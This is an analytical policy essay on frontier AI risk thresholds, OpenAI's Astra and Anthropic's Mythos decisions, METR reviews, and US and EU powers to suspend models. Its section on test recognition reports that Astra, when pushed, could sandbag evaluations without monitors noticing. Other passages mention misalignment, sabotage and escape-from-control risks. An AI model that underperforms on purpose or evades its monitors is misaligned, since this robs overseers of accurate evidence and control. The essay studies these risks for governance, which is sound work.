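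In May 2026, OpenAI announced a separate document for these legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It includes estimates of how likely and how severe the harm would be from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI therefore uses something closer to risk thresholds in this framework and capability thresholds in its other one. The EU code doesn't set a number for acceptable risk, so two signatories could set quite different limits.

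### From definition to decision: OpenAI's Astra

The clearest example of a model crossing a company's highest threshold is OpenAI's Astra, which crossed the Critical cyber threshold in August 2026. The concern is that one person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by breaking into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own. As the table shows, a model meets the definition if it can exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack.

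OpenAI tests for these abilities indirectly, starting with automated tests. It chooses in advance the scores, called *indicative thresholds*, that would suggest a model may have crossed the line. It can then order closer study, such as having experts direct the model at difficult targets. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI's announcements about Astra don't include the score it had chosen as the warning.

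On 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in its Astra model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company had voluntarily told the government of its plans.

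OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In the expert assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also found a way to gain full control of a machine with a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user account. OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold.

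OpenAI released Astra two days later. By then it had trained the model to refuse 91.5% of the requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters and account monitoring might have stopped the other 8.5%. At first, only a small group of testers had access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI also monitored Astra for misbehaviour whenever the model used tools. It had estimated that such monitoring within the company took about 20% as much compute as the work being monitored.

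Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt is debatable. The framework required a halt only until the company had specified safeguards for Critical models, and a critic had pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it hadn't specified any. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Instead, it announced a rewrite on 18 August (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026) and approved Astra under the old text. In its defence, OpenAI stopped the work it considered unsafe and spent weeks strengthening its protections. But it wrote the standard for those protections after a model had apparently crossed the threshold, and then judged its own compliance.

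The threshold was only one of OpenAI's reasons for slowing down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. It attributes these delays to early evidence about Astra and to the July break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. The framework had no rule for a weaker model that caused a real incident.

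### Where careful assessors can disagree

The published evidence on Astra covers a browser, a browser engine and an operating system. A strict assessor might reasonably say that these aren't "many" critical systems, and ask for evidence on power-station controls or hospital networks as well. OpenAI took the more cautious view that they are, which is also reasonable because billions of people depend on browsers and operating systems.

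Biological thresholds are harder to apply, because they depend on how much a model helps and therefore on what the user would have had without it. Suppose that 20% of novices can complete a difficult laboratory task with a new model's help. All the figures here are invented:

| What the comparison group can use | Success without the new model | Success with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 5% | 20% | 4-fold |
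| The best AI models of 2023 | 8% | 20% | 2.5-fold |
| A rival's current model with weak safeguards | 18% | 20% | 1.1-fold |

OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the 2021 comparison. Anthropic suggests a world with only the best models of 2023 as the baseline for its novel-weapons threshold. The last row resembles the comparison Google DeepMind may make when deciding whether a release's remaining risk is acceptable.

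Comparing a model with a baseline from a fixed year shows how much AI has added in total, while comparing it with rivals' current models shows how much this release would add. The second comparison is more useful for judging what happens if one company holds back one model, but it can hide a large increase in risk over time. If ten successive releases each raised the success rate by 15%, none would look very important, but together they would raise it about fourfold.

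Assessors can also agree on the numbers but disagree about what "significantly" means. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages, from the initial idea, through acquiring and growing the agent, to releasing it. If a novice has a 50% chance of getting through each stage, the chance of completing all five is about 3%. A model that guarantees success at one stage raises that chance to only about 6%, while a model that raises the chance at every stage to 80% raises it to about 33%. An assessor looking for a large effect at a single stage would worry about the first model and might miss the second, which is far more dangerous.

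Anthropic has had the same trouble with its threshold for AI research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but Anthropic (2026) admitted on its policy page that ruling this out was getting harder and involved "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which the policy would have required only above the threshold. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version. When a company isn't sure whether a model has crossed a threshold, acting as if it has is probably the best policy, provided the safeguards are easy enough to adopt, which is true of a report but not of a halt.

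### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos-class models followed the if-then pattern. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their own software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a general-use version with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic widened access once it thought these safeguards were good enough, although the model still had the dangerous ability.

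But no threshold in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* required Anthropic to restrict Mythos. The July version has no cyber threshold, and its changelog doesn't mention removing one since April. The company acted at its own discretion, which the policy allows. An update on 2 April had just clarified that Anthropic could pause development or deployment even when the policy didn't require it.

The two cases show that a written threshold is a poor predictor of caution. OpenAI had a detailed cyber threshold, but it released Astra to the public four weeks after concluding that the model might have crossed it. Anthropic had no such threshold, yet it kept Mythos-class models from general release for about two months. A written threshold still lets outsiders compare what OpenAI did with what it had promised. They had no published standard for judging Anthropic's decisions on Mythos and Fable, and within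 days of Fable's release Anthropic and the US government were arguing about whether the model's safeguards were good enough.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's policy has another threshold, for models that could sabotage the company's own work in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. In August 2026 the company argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's opinion in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do such damage, and much less because of its safeguards and alignment training.

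That kind of reassurance lasts only until the models improve. The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

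METR had much more access for its next review, which covered automated research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both findings can be true because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger does. Two organisations can therefore agree about the risk and still disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, even when one has shown the other a great deal of its private data.

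The disagreement could have practical consequences because Anthropic's policy classes a model as "highly capable" once the company concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic must then get an outside review of any significantly redacted risk report on the model, and its promises to delay development in certain competitive situations begin to apply. Both depend on Anthropic's own conclusion, so METR's doubts don't trigger them.

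### Models that recognise tests

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes a clean result less reassuring. A model might behave well because it recognises the test, or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task (*sandbagging*). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra found that when OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could underperform in tests without the monitors noticing. This shows that Astra can hide an ability, but not that it does so unprompted.

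A clean test record can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises some of the tests. Suppose a model would misbehave 20% of the time when it thought nobody was checking. If it recognised none of 100 tests, its chance of passing them all would be about one in five billion, so a clean record would be very strong evidence against that rate of misbehaviour. If it recognised 90 of the tests and behaved well in all of them, only the other ten would measure its normal behaviour, and its chance of a clean record would be 11%.

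Under OpenAI's framework, testers should either find ways around sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on tests, or assume the highest ability that the results allow. Neither is easy if testers don't know how much the model is underperforming. A test that reveals a dangerous ability is still good evidence, because a model can't fake a working exploit. It is therefore easier for developers to show that a model has crossed a capability threshold than to show that it hasn't.

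## How much danger must be shown before a government may stop a model?

The European Commission can restrict a model without showing that an attack is imminent. No American statute gives anyone a comparable power designed for AI models. The two most detailed federal texts of 2026, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's leaked draft bill, would both require an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary switch a model off and defend the decision afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge first.

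### California and New York kept disclosure and dropped the ban

California's S.B. 1047 combined reporting with a power to restrict. A developer whose model passed the compute and cost thresholds would have had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred the developer from releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

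The bill's critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill didn't specify how many deaths counted as mass casualties or how probable a harm had to be before the risk was unreasonable. Opponents thought this vagueness would frighten developers, especially those who publish their models' weights and can't control what other people do with them. Supporters replied that courts already decide what counts as reasonable care in negligence cases.

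The state attorney general would have enforced the ban by asking a court for an injunction. In August 2024, partly at Anthropic's request, legislators limited penalties to violations that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, but the attorney general could still seek an injunction when neither condition was met. S.B. 1047 therefore also required the government to go to court before stopping a model, but it didn't require the danger to be imminent.

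Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, supported the bill, as did Elon Musk and more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, along with Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. After the August amendments, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he wasn't certain.

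California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Most of his veto message was about scope. He thought a law covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", and he objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations but no ban on risky releases. Anthropic was the first major AI company to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. It preferred the bill's disclosure requirements to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had opposed SB 1047, praised SB 53's "measure of legislative restraint", as quoted in AI News' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53,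 Breaking with Tech Opposition*.

Newsom signed SB 53 even though it kept the compute threshold, which suggests that he objected more to SB 1047's ban and other heavy duties. The comparison is imperfect because legislators also dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement, and applied the heavier duties only to companies with large revenues.

New York made a similar change. Its original RAISE Act banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The March 2026 amendments deleted the ban and adopted California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This cut the casualty threshold by about half, but developers had little reason to object because the threshold now only determines which risks they must write about.

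Disclosure requirements therefore survived in both states, but the restriction didn't. SB 53 can still penalise a dangerous release indirectly. A large developer must follow its own published framework, so if it has promised not to release a certain kind of model without safeguards, it can be fined up to $1 million for breaking that promise. However, the state can't decide what the developer promises, and the developer can change the promise.

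### How the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would work

The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary the power that the states gave up. Under the text introduced in the U.S. House, the Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could be narrow, such as one barring a model from answering questions about virology or limiting it to vetted customers.

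The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why there was no time for it. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing. If it makes the request on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April, and the provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest. To keep the model off longer, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one lapses, with a written finding and the facts behind it. A final order issued on 12 April would last until 11 July. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each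 renewal would need a new finding on current facts.

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define that term, and the Secretary may choose the hearing officer. A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Under this deferential standard, the judge would ask whether the Secretary had a sensible basis for the decision rather than decide afresh whether the model is dangerous.

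Developers have the least protection at the provisional stage. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse instead, no judge would rule on whether the evidence had justified it. A company could therefore lose the use of its best model for 45 days on one official's preliminary judgement. The Secretary couldn't issue another provisional order on the same facts, and would have to send each order to Congress within three days.

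An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't escape it through fine-tuning or distillation. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years. The Office of Rep. Trahan describes the emergency section as the only way any federal actor could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, a limit that would also bind the president.

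### What Anthropic's draft would change

Anthropic's draft sets the same minimum level of harm. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) describes the draft's standard as a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above that level. To block a model, Commerce would have to take its evidence to a judge in the same federal court that would review orders under the FRONTIER Act, as TechSpot reported. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators, according to Hashim.

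| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Harm floor | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Dangers that count | Help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model acting alone; escape from control | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from control |
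| Required risk | "Present or impending", foreseeable and material | Foreseeable and imminent |
| Who decides first | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge |
| Warning from an outside evaluator | Within 72 hours, for very large developers | Within 72 hours |
| Burden of proof | On the Secretary, at a hearing after the order | On Commerce, before any order |
| How the court treats the government's judgement | Accepts it unless arbitrary or unlawful | Gives it no special weight |
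| Harm caused by the order | Not part of the required finding | The judge must consider it |
| Other federal bodies | May not restrict a model on this ground | May not suspend a model |

The last row needs a qualification, because Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft would leave export controls and the government's other national security powers in place. If so, the administration could still have acted against Fable 5 as it did in June, and it might prefer using those powers to a hearing before a sceptical judge.

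The FRONTIER Act might not prevent a repeat either. It would make an order unenforceable if the government issued it substantially because of imminent catastrophic risk, but officials could give another reason, such as a suspicion that a Chinese group had access to the model.

### Should the government act before a judge agrees?

Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that under Anthropic's draft the judge would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it in use. He also noted that the draft would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending models because of catastrophic risk. Hashim reports that Calvin concluded a court order against a frontier model would probably be harder to get under the draft than under existing law.

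Calvin's first point is right about the text, though its effect may be smaller than it sounds. Commerce would have to prove a risk of mass casualties to succeed, so the judge would already be aware of the danger. Judges also normally weigh the harm to a defendant before granting an injunction. But they normally weigh the harm of doing nothing too, and a developer's lawyers could argue that Congress left that harm out of the text on purpose.

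Commerce might also have trouble finding evidence. The developer would choose and pay its evaluator. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks this evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. LawAI's Charlie Bullock had already warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to be lenient. If he is right, Commerce could go to court with a weak report that the judge has no duty to defer to.

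Hashim did think the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. He liked its security rules and its treatment of containment failures and automated AI research.

Cimino replied that stopping a model is a substantial power that someone could abuse. Anthropic wanted courts to be able to act on a model as quickly as they can on urgent workplace or chemical dangers, while still applying a meaningful standard. He conceded that the standard must not be so strict that the government could never stop a model in a real emergency. He said that Anthropic had copied its harm floor from California, that falling below it wouldn't protect a company from liability, and that it was probably time to reconsider the figures.

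His comparison with workplaces is fair, but US law uses both approaches. If a federal inspector finds an imminent danger in a factory, the Labor Department has to ask a court to order the employer to remove it. A mine inspector who finds one can order everyone out immediately, and the mine's operator can contest the order later. Congress presumably gave mine inspectors more power because an explosion can kill dozens of people before a court can act.

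Mowshowitz thinks frontier AI is more like the mine, although he doesn't use that example. Some AI accidents would be irreversible, so he wants the government to take a model down first and argue later. He says the government already did this with Fable 5, in a "terrible ad hoc fashion", and he would prefer a formal process that let the developer quickly challenge the decision in court.

Going to court first need not take long. In workplace cases, a judge can issue a temporary order of up to five days without hearing from the employer. A delay of a day or two would rarely matter for a model that a company runs on its own computers and has been selling for months. It could matter a great deal if a developer was about to publish a model's weights, because nobody could take them back.

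The rule against deference is probably the bigger obstacle. Officials with classified evidence and specialist staff might still lose because a judge with no technical training found the company's experts equally convincing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same evidence would probably be enough.

But some evidence also supports Anthropic's fear of abuse. Commerce kept Fable 5 under export controls for 18 days without a published standard. Under the FRONTIER Act, the department could have issued a provisional order and withdrawn it 18 days later without any court reviewing the evidence. The Secretary would at least have had to claim that the jailbreak threatened harm above the floor.

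A compromise could let the Secretary act immediately but require a judge to review the order within, say, a week. Developers would get a court hearing sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, and the government wouldn't have to leave a dangerous model running in the meantime. Mowshowitz prefers something close to this, a formal mechanism with a quick challenge.

### Anthropic's position since the leak

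The draft's standard was stricter than the language Anthropic had used in June. Anthropic's framework, which accompanied an essay by Amodei, called for government to be able to block or deter models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". It did not say the risk had to be imminent, though it also warned against heavy-handed regulatory power.

In November Amodei went further than the framework, writing that the government should be able to block commercial releases, and also frontier training and internal use, if they present "an unacceptable risk to the public". He asked for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This sounds more like the FRONTIER Act's orders than a petition to a judge. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, agreed that the government should have this power, but thought disputed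 judgement calls were unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still preferred such calls to letting companies weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

In passages quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum for safety regulation and should not weaken companies' liability for harm. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He said Anthropic would nonetheless stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

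On 7 December, Anthropic's CEO said that he had not read the leaked text himself. Some congressional offices had asked for legislative language, and his team had gone beyond its task by producing a complete document with overly broad preemption wording, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He added that Anthropic's regulatory position had not changed, which is hard to reconcile with a spokesperson's statement in October that the bill represented the company's proposals. Either the draft was stricter than Anthropic's real position on blocking models, or the position changed after the backlash.

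### What the harm floor and "imminent" leave out

The FRONTIER Act's floor limits only one emergency power, and victims could still sue, so TechSpot was a little unfair to joke that a model causing $999 million in damage and killing 49 people apparently "isn't really a problem". But the floor does exclude some serious harms. It counts only harm from a single incident, so 300 separate ransomware attacks that cost $10 million each would not qualify, despite doing $3 billion in damage altogether.

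Mowshowitz calls the floor a compromise between worried people, who want it lower, and the industry, which wants it higher. He thinks the July break-in at Hugging Face has strengthened the case for lowering it. The break-in apparently caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so Commerce could have acted under either text only by arguing that OpenAI's agents might soon do something much worse.

The word "imminent" is harder to interpret than the numbers. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm above the floor. Read literally, this means the risk must be present or impending but the harm can be years away, whereas in ordinary speech an imminent attack is about to happen. Any model that creates a material risk of such harm today would meet the definition, so "imminent"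 would add almost nothing to "catastrophic risk".

A developer would argue that Congress must have meant something by the word "imminent". A court could look to other safety laws for a middle reading. Under federal workplace law, a danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone before the normal enforcement process could remove it, so the test depends on how long that process takes. The law on toxic chemicals has a similar test.

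The middle reading would suit AI fairly well. Under the FRONTIER Act's ordinary process, a very large developer has 14 days to respond to an evaluator's criticisms and must report to Commerce within 30 days. An emergency order would be justified if a misused model could plausibly cause a catastrophe sooner than that. The planned release of a dangerous open-weight model would also justify one, since the ordinary process would have no effect once the weights were public.

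### Can anyone estimate the probability?

Neither federal text specifies how likely a harm above the floor must be. For example, a 20% chance of 50 deaths and a 0.1% chance of 10,000 deaths both amount to 10 expected deaths. The first is just below the floor, since the bills require *more than* 50. The second is above it, but a judge might consider a one-in-a-thousand chance too small to be material.

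Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, discussed how to set both parts. One example is a rule that an AI system must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage. They thought risk thresholds were more principled than capability thresholds because risk thresholds directly concern the harm people want to avoid. The main drawback was that nobody could estimate the risks reliably.

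Other industries use numerical risk targets. US nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation, and aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure of an aircraft system per billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate these rates because they have long records of how pumps, valves and engines fail, but no such record exists for pathogens made with an AI model's help.

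Suppose an official tries anyway, by multiplying three guesses about a model that might help with a biological attack. All the figures are invented:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who would seriously try each year | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Chance that each gets help past the safeguards | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| Added chance of success with that help | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| **Added chance of an attack each year** | 0.01% | 0.9% | 37% |

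The highest estimate is about 3,700 times the lowest, though none of the guesses is absurd. Developers can test the safeguards and use laboratory trials to roughly estimate the added chance of success. They can learn very little from tests about how many people would try. Intelligence agencies know more, but much of what they know is secret.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 skilled forecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If models had that ability but there were safeguards on them and on companies that sell synthetic DNA, the estimate was about 0.4%. These are informed opinions about something that has almost never happened, so a court could reasonably give them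 little weight, but they do suggest that safeguards matter about as much as capability.

The probability that justifies a suspension should also depend on how bad the harm would be. Suppose that 45 days without a leading model costs its developer and users $6 billion, and that preventing a death is worth $10 million, roughly what US agencies assume. If the suspension would prevent the attack, it is worth the cost when the chance of an attack during those 45 days exceeds:

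- 6%, if the attack would kill 10,000 people
- 0.06%, if it would kill a million
- no probability at all, if it would kill 51, because those deaths count as only about $510 million.

In this example, even a certain harm just above the floor wouldn't justify switching off a leading model completely, but a narrow restriction costing $50 million could easily be worthwhile. The FRONTIER Act uses a similar comparison in its ordinary audits, where the evaluator assesses whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but not in the finding for an emergency order.

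The burden of proof determines how sure a judge must be that a risk exists, which is a separate question from how large the risk must be. A judge could be 90% sure that a model creates a 1% chance of catastrophe, or 30% sure that it creates a 50% chance. The federal texts differ mostly on the burden of proof and leave whoever decides to judge how large the risk must be.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung advised companies to use rough risk estimates to set capability thresholds, and then to base decisions mainly on those thresholds. They thought regulators should eventually define the acceptable level of risk, because regulators have more legitimacy than companies. The FRONTIER Act allows this approach. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing a danger, Commerce must apply them before making a final finding. For example, Commerce could announce in advance how much help to novices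 would normally count as a material risk. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish methods.

### What the European Commission can do

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to limit sales of a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Act sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the harm to be imminent. This is formally a request, but a provider that ignores it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

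The Commission would usually start by requesting information. A panel of independent scientists can also warn it that a model poses a concrete risk. The Commission can then evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model through an interface or to its source code. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce the risk. It may first hold talks with the provider, and it can make any promises the provider offers legally binding.

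This is a lower bar than in either federal text. Systemic risks include foreseeable large-scale harm to public health or security, so the Commission doesn't need to count casualties or find an attacker. But it must act proportionately, and a provider can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. The process is likely to be slow if the provider resists.

The Commission's power is weaker in one respect. It applies to models on the European market, so the Commission can't simply order an American laboratory to stop training a model or using it internally. The FRONTIER Act would cover both training and internal use.

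### The Senate proposals

Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting a bipartisan AI safety bill in September. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said the bill was the only viable option before 2027 and might be introduced within a week. Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", a scope that might leave out cyberattacks and loss of control. The senators had not yet released the text.

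Disagreements with Anthropic later put the agreement on hold, according to sources cited by Newsquawk, a financial news service. Its commentary describes a choice between the transparency rules that industry prefers and a regulator with a standing power to intervene. If that is right, the Senate got stuck on the same issue as California and New York. Anthropic supports, in principle, a power to block models, so it may have objected to the details.

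Senator Bernie Sanders wants a stricter rule that would not require the government to show that a particular model is dangerous. In September he was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. The ban is not law, but TechSpot reported in October that developers who broke it could face 20 years in prison. The government would have to decide which systems count as superintelligent, but it would not have to predict an attack.

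Representative Ro Khanna has proposed requiring certification for new models, creating a new federal agency, and introducing criminal penalties for companies. Certification usually puts the burden of proof on the company, as with new medicines, so a model stays off the market if nobody can tell whether it is safe. Under the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft, the same model would stay on the market.

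### One dangerous model under each rule

A hypothetical model has just finished training. In tests, people with no laboratory experience complete the hardest steps in making a dangerous pathogen four times as often with its help. The developer's filters block most of the relevant requests, but not all. No intelligence agency knows of anyone planning an attack. The developer is large enough for every rule to apply, and plans to release the model next week in the United States and Europe.

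| Rule | Who could stop the model | When | What they would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Nobody, on the ground of danger alone | – | A fine is possible if the developer breaks its own framework |
| S.B. 1047 (vetoed) | State court, at the attorney general's request | Before release | An unreasonable risk of mass casualties |
| Original RAISE Act (amended) | State court, at the attorney general's request | Before release | An unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries |
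| EU AI Act | European Commission | Probably after release | A systemic risk that makes the restriction necessary and appropriate |
| US export controls | Commerce Department | Immediately, for foreign users | No public AI-specific standard |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Commerce Secretary | Immediately, even during training | A preliminary determination that the risk is present or impending |
| Anthropic's draft (leaked) | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | After a petition | A foreseeable and imminent risk, with no deference to Commerce |
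| Amodei's November principle | Government, through an administrative process | During training or before release | An unacceptable risk to the public |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the licensed evaluator would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary if it judged the risk imminent. The Secretary could then stop the release the same day. The developer's best argument would be that the risk isn't imminent because nobody is planning an attack. The Secretary would answer that anyone could begin as soon as the model was on sale, and would win on the literal reading of the definition. The developer could also argue that the model only repeats public information, which the bill excludes. A fourfold rise in success would count against that argument if the comparison group already had the internet and textbooks.

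The same evidence would probably fail under Anthropic's draft unless the judge read "imminent" broadly. Commerce could show what novices did in a test, but could not name an attacker or estimate when one might appear. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm its customers. The judge might rule differently if the developer planned to publish the weights, because by the time evidence of a plot appeared, the government would be unable to stop the model from spreading.

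S.B. 1047 would have been easier to use here than Anthropic's draft, although both require a court. Without having to identify an attacker, the attorney general would have argued that releasing the model with leaky filters was unreasonable when the developer could have fixed them first. That argument compares the risk with the burden of avoiding it, and another month of work on the filters is a small burden compared with a pandemic.

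In Europe, the developer would have to deal with the risk under its own safety framework before release. If the Commission thought the filters inadequate, it could evaluate the model and ask for better ones, and restrict sales if the developer refused. The evidence would strongly support the Commission's case, but it might need weeks or months to act.

If officials knew of a plot to misuse a model, most of these differences would disappear. Commerce could satisfy a judge under Anthropic's draft, and police could arrest the plotters without any AI law. The choice of trigger matters most when a model looks dangerous but nobody has yet tried to misuse it. That is also when it is hardest to be sure that stopping the model isn't a mistake.

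## Can rival developers and campaigners agree on a limit to AI capability?

So far, rival developers and campaigners agree only that they may need a limit. OpenAI and Anthropic both say the industry should control the pace of AI development, but they disagree about what to measure, and there is no shared numerical limit yet. Campaigners for a sharper slowdown have proposed numerical limits, and the leading models exceeded the strictest of these years ago.

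### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for a way to slow AI down (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which later reached 1,171 signatures, warns that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the government to support international work on technical and political tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

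The letter asks for tools but doesn't ask anyone to use them yet. It doesn't specify a measure of capability, the level at which a slowdown would begin, or who would decide. This probably helped it attract signatures, since people who wanted to stop at once could sign it, as could those who wanted a way to stop in an emergency but hoped never to need it. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

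Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, signed. Four months later they were publicly debating which measure to use.

### Loss and perplexity

Pachocki's candidate is *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Here are two invented models reading the same four tokens:

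| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the first token | 50% | 60% |
| Second token | 25% | 40% |
| Third token | 80% | 90% |
| Fourth token | 10% | 20% |
| **Loss** | 1.15 | 0.79 |
| **Perplexity** | 3.2 | 2.2 |

Model A's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice between 3.2 equally likely tokens. Model B is better because its equivalent number is lower. OpenAI calls the loss "log-perplexity".

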